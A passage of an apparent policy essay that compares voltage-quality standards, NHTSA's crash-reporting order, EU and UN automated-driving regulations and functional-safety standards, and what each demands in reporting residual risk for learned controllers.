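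A second limit requires all of these averages to be between 15% below and 10% above the nominal value, or from 195.5 to 253 volts. The tolerated periods can therefore include low averages but not high ones. Ten-minute averages can also hide short extremes. Five minutes at 180 volts followed by five at 280 would average about 235 volts by the root-mean-square method that the standard uses, although the higher voltage could destroy appliances. The standard covers short dips and surges separately, but mostly gives typical values for them rather than firm limits. Its main limits also apply only under normal operating conditions, which exclude events such as major storms.

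The usual cost budget of 25 also tolerates some exceedance, but the voltage rule is more informative because it states the averaging period, the share of each week that must comply, and an outer limit. Tolerating exceedance is much more acceptable when the result is a slightly dim lamp than when a robot is operating among people. A 95% rule for the keep-out zone would allow 8.4 hours of intrusion a week.

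### US crash reports without mileage

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a notice published on 26 May, describes the current duties. The order covers 106 named companies and applies when an automated system was on at the time of a crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

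| Crash | Driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD | Automated driving, such as Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | within five days | within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | no report | within five days |
| Property damage only | no report | monthly, if it meets certain conditions |

A monthly report is due if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck something. This leaves out many minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. The 2025 changes removed some minor crashes from the reports, so a drop in reported crashes since then doesn't necessarily mean the cars have become safer.

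NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year for driver assistance and 5,400 for automated driving. These totals can't show which technology is safer, because the reporting criteria differ and NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how far the vehicles drove.

NHTSA says that this is outside the purpose of the order, which it calls an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and says is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It argues that collecting mileage would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. It rejected a duty to report near misses for similar reasons. It also declined to require independent checks before companies file, because checks would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh.

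These are good reasons for a defect-reporting system to accept unverified crash reports. One clear description of a car driving into a barrier can justify an investigation without mileage data. The argument about burden is weaker for fleets of automated cars, which record their own driving. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report on automated driving. If each spent an hour a month totalling its miles, that would add 804 hours a year, or about 4% of the 19,208 hours the agency expects companies to spend on the order. Carmakers would find it harder to collect complete mileage from privately owned cars with driver assistance, and a breakdown by road type would take more work for everyone.

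The senators who questioned Tesla's claims also asked for changes to the order. In the letter from the Office of Senator Markey, they propose that companies report mileage, the number of vehicles, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also want companies to report incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations, blocked emergency vehicles and dangerous behaviour around school buses. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo also want developers to release detailed mileage, and wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no company except Waymo that had done so.

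NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May but plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It said it would continue to consider the 30-second window, and that the public may be able to comment on the order's scope if the agency publishes a proposal.

### European and UN rules for automated driving

European rules require incident rates as well as individual reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles for certain uses, including driving in a predefined area. Its original text requires the manufacturer to notify authorities without delay of critical occurrences, meaning collisions that cause injuries needing medical help, damage above a threshold, or an airbag deployment. The manufacturer must also report some problems within a month and submit a yearly report that gives incidents per hour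 of operation or per kilometre.

The yearly report includes events that may not involve a crash, such as driving outside the conditions the system was designed for or failing to stop safely when necessary. These resemble the residual violations that a simulator counts. Manufacturers send the reports to the authorities, but the reporting rules do not require them to publish the reports.

The regulation also defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. When manufacturers set acceptance criteria, they must consider available accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, and current technology. A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but allows other measures if the manufacturer can show that they also rule out unreasonable risk.

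Showing this rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At the 25 mph that Kalra and Paddock assumed, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven by September 2026. At that speed, the US death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about three times the suggested limit. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence, and the regulation also calls for simulation, track tests and audits.

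Some of its driving requirements also specify which collisions a car must avoid. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision when the time left before impact is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum braking deceleration, ρ is its delay before braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. With the regulation's values for seated and belted passengers, the formula gives 1.64 seconds at a speed difference of 60 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. These rules account for severity and for what braking can achieve, and under them a manufacturer cannot offset one failure with a good average.

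The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment mainly added specific rules for automated valet parking and removed a limit on how many such vehicles manufacturers could have approved.

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two related texts in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN Regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object to the draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of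 them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said that the new rules should enter into force in about a month, which is too early for the UN Regulation.

The global text doesn't automatically change national law either. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and may give notice that it cannot. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what US regulators consider good evidence.

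The UN texts require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, record safety data, and monitor vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says manufacturers must also report "critical and significant occurrences". The draft that Sidley reviewed contained general requirements, such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance limits. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests.

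It makes sense not to set a single crash-rate limit for vehicles as different as airport shuttles and motorway lorries. But two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with very different measures of a competent driver, and authorities would struggle to compare their results. Guidance on report templates and safety performance indicators may help. A status document on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed these topics as settled in April, while work continued on examples of reportable occurrences.

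### How the rules compare with research practice

Each rule demands something that papers on learned controllers often leave out, but none requires a complete account of residual violations.

| Rule | What it asks for | Comparison with a baseline | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | failures per hour or per demand | used to work out how much protection is needed | barely mentioned |
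| ISO 26262 | a severity-based level for each hazard | none | left to ISO/PAS 8800 |
| ISO 21448 | a justified limit on remaining risk | allowed | some guidance |
| ISO 10218 | force and pressure in each contact | none | same limits for all |
| ISO 14971 | disclosure of significant residual risks | benefits may justify a risk | no specific rules |
| UL 4600 | claims checked during use | allowed | covered explicitly |
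| EN 50160 | share of time outside a range, with an outer limit | none | same limits for all |
| Standing General Order | individual crashes | none | no specific rules |
| EU regulation | incidents per hour or kilometre | built into the definition of risk | no specific rules |

The rules that allow a baseline use a carefully driven car, which is demanding and which people already accept on the road. Most simulation papers use an unconstrained policy like U, which has no such standing. A manufacturer could satisfy the European definition with a relative claim, but would still have to report incident rates to the authorities afterwards.

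It would be unfair to expect every research controller to meet these standards. Most exist only in simulation, where violations hurt nobody, and researchers need to publish ideas long before anyone can test them for 30 million hours. Researchers can also be more open than regulated companies. Many publish their code and the results for every seed, while a manufacturer may show its safety case only to an assessor or an authority. But a company that cites simulation results to sell a robot can't use the excuse that its controller is only research, and its customers will need violation rates for the conditions they plan to use the robot in.
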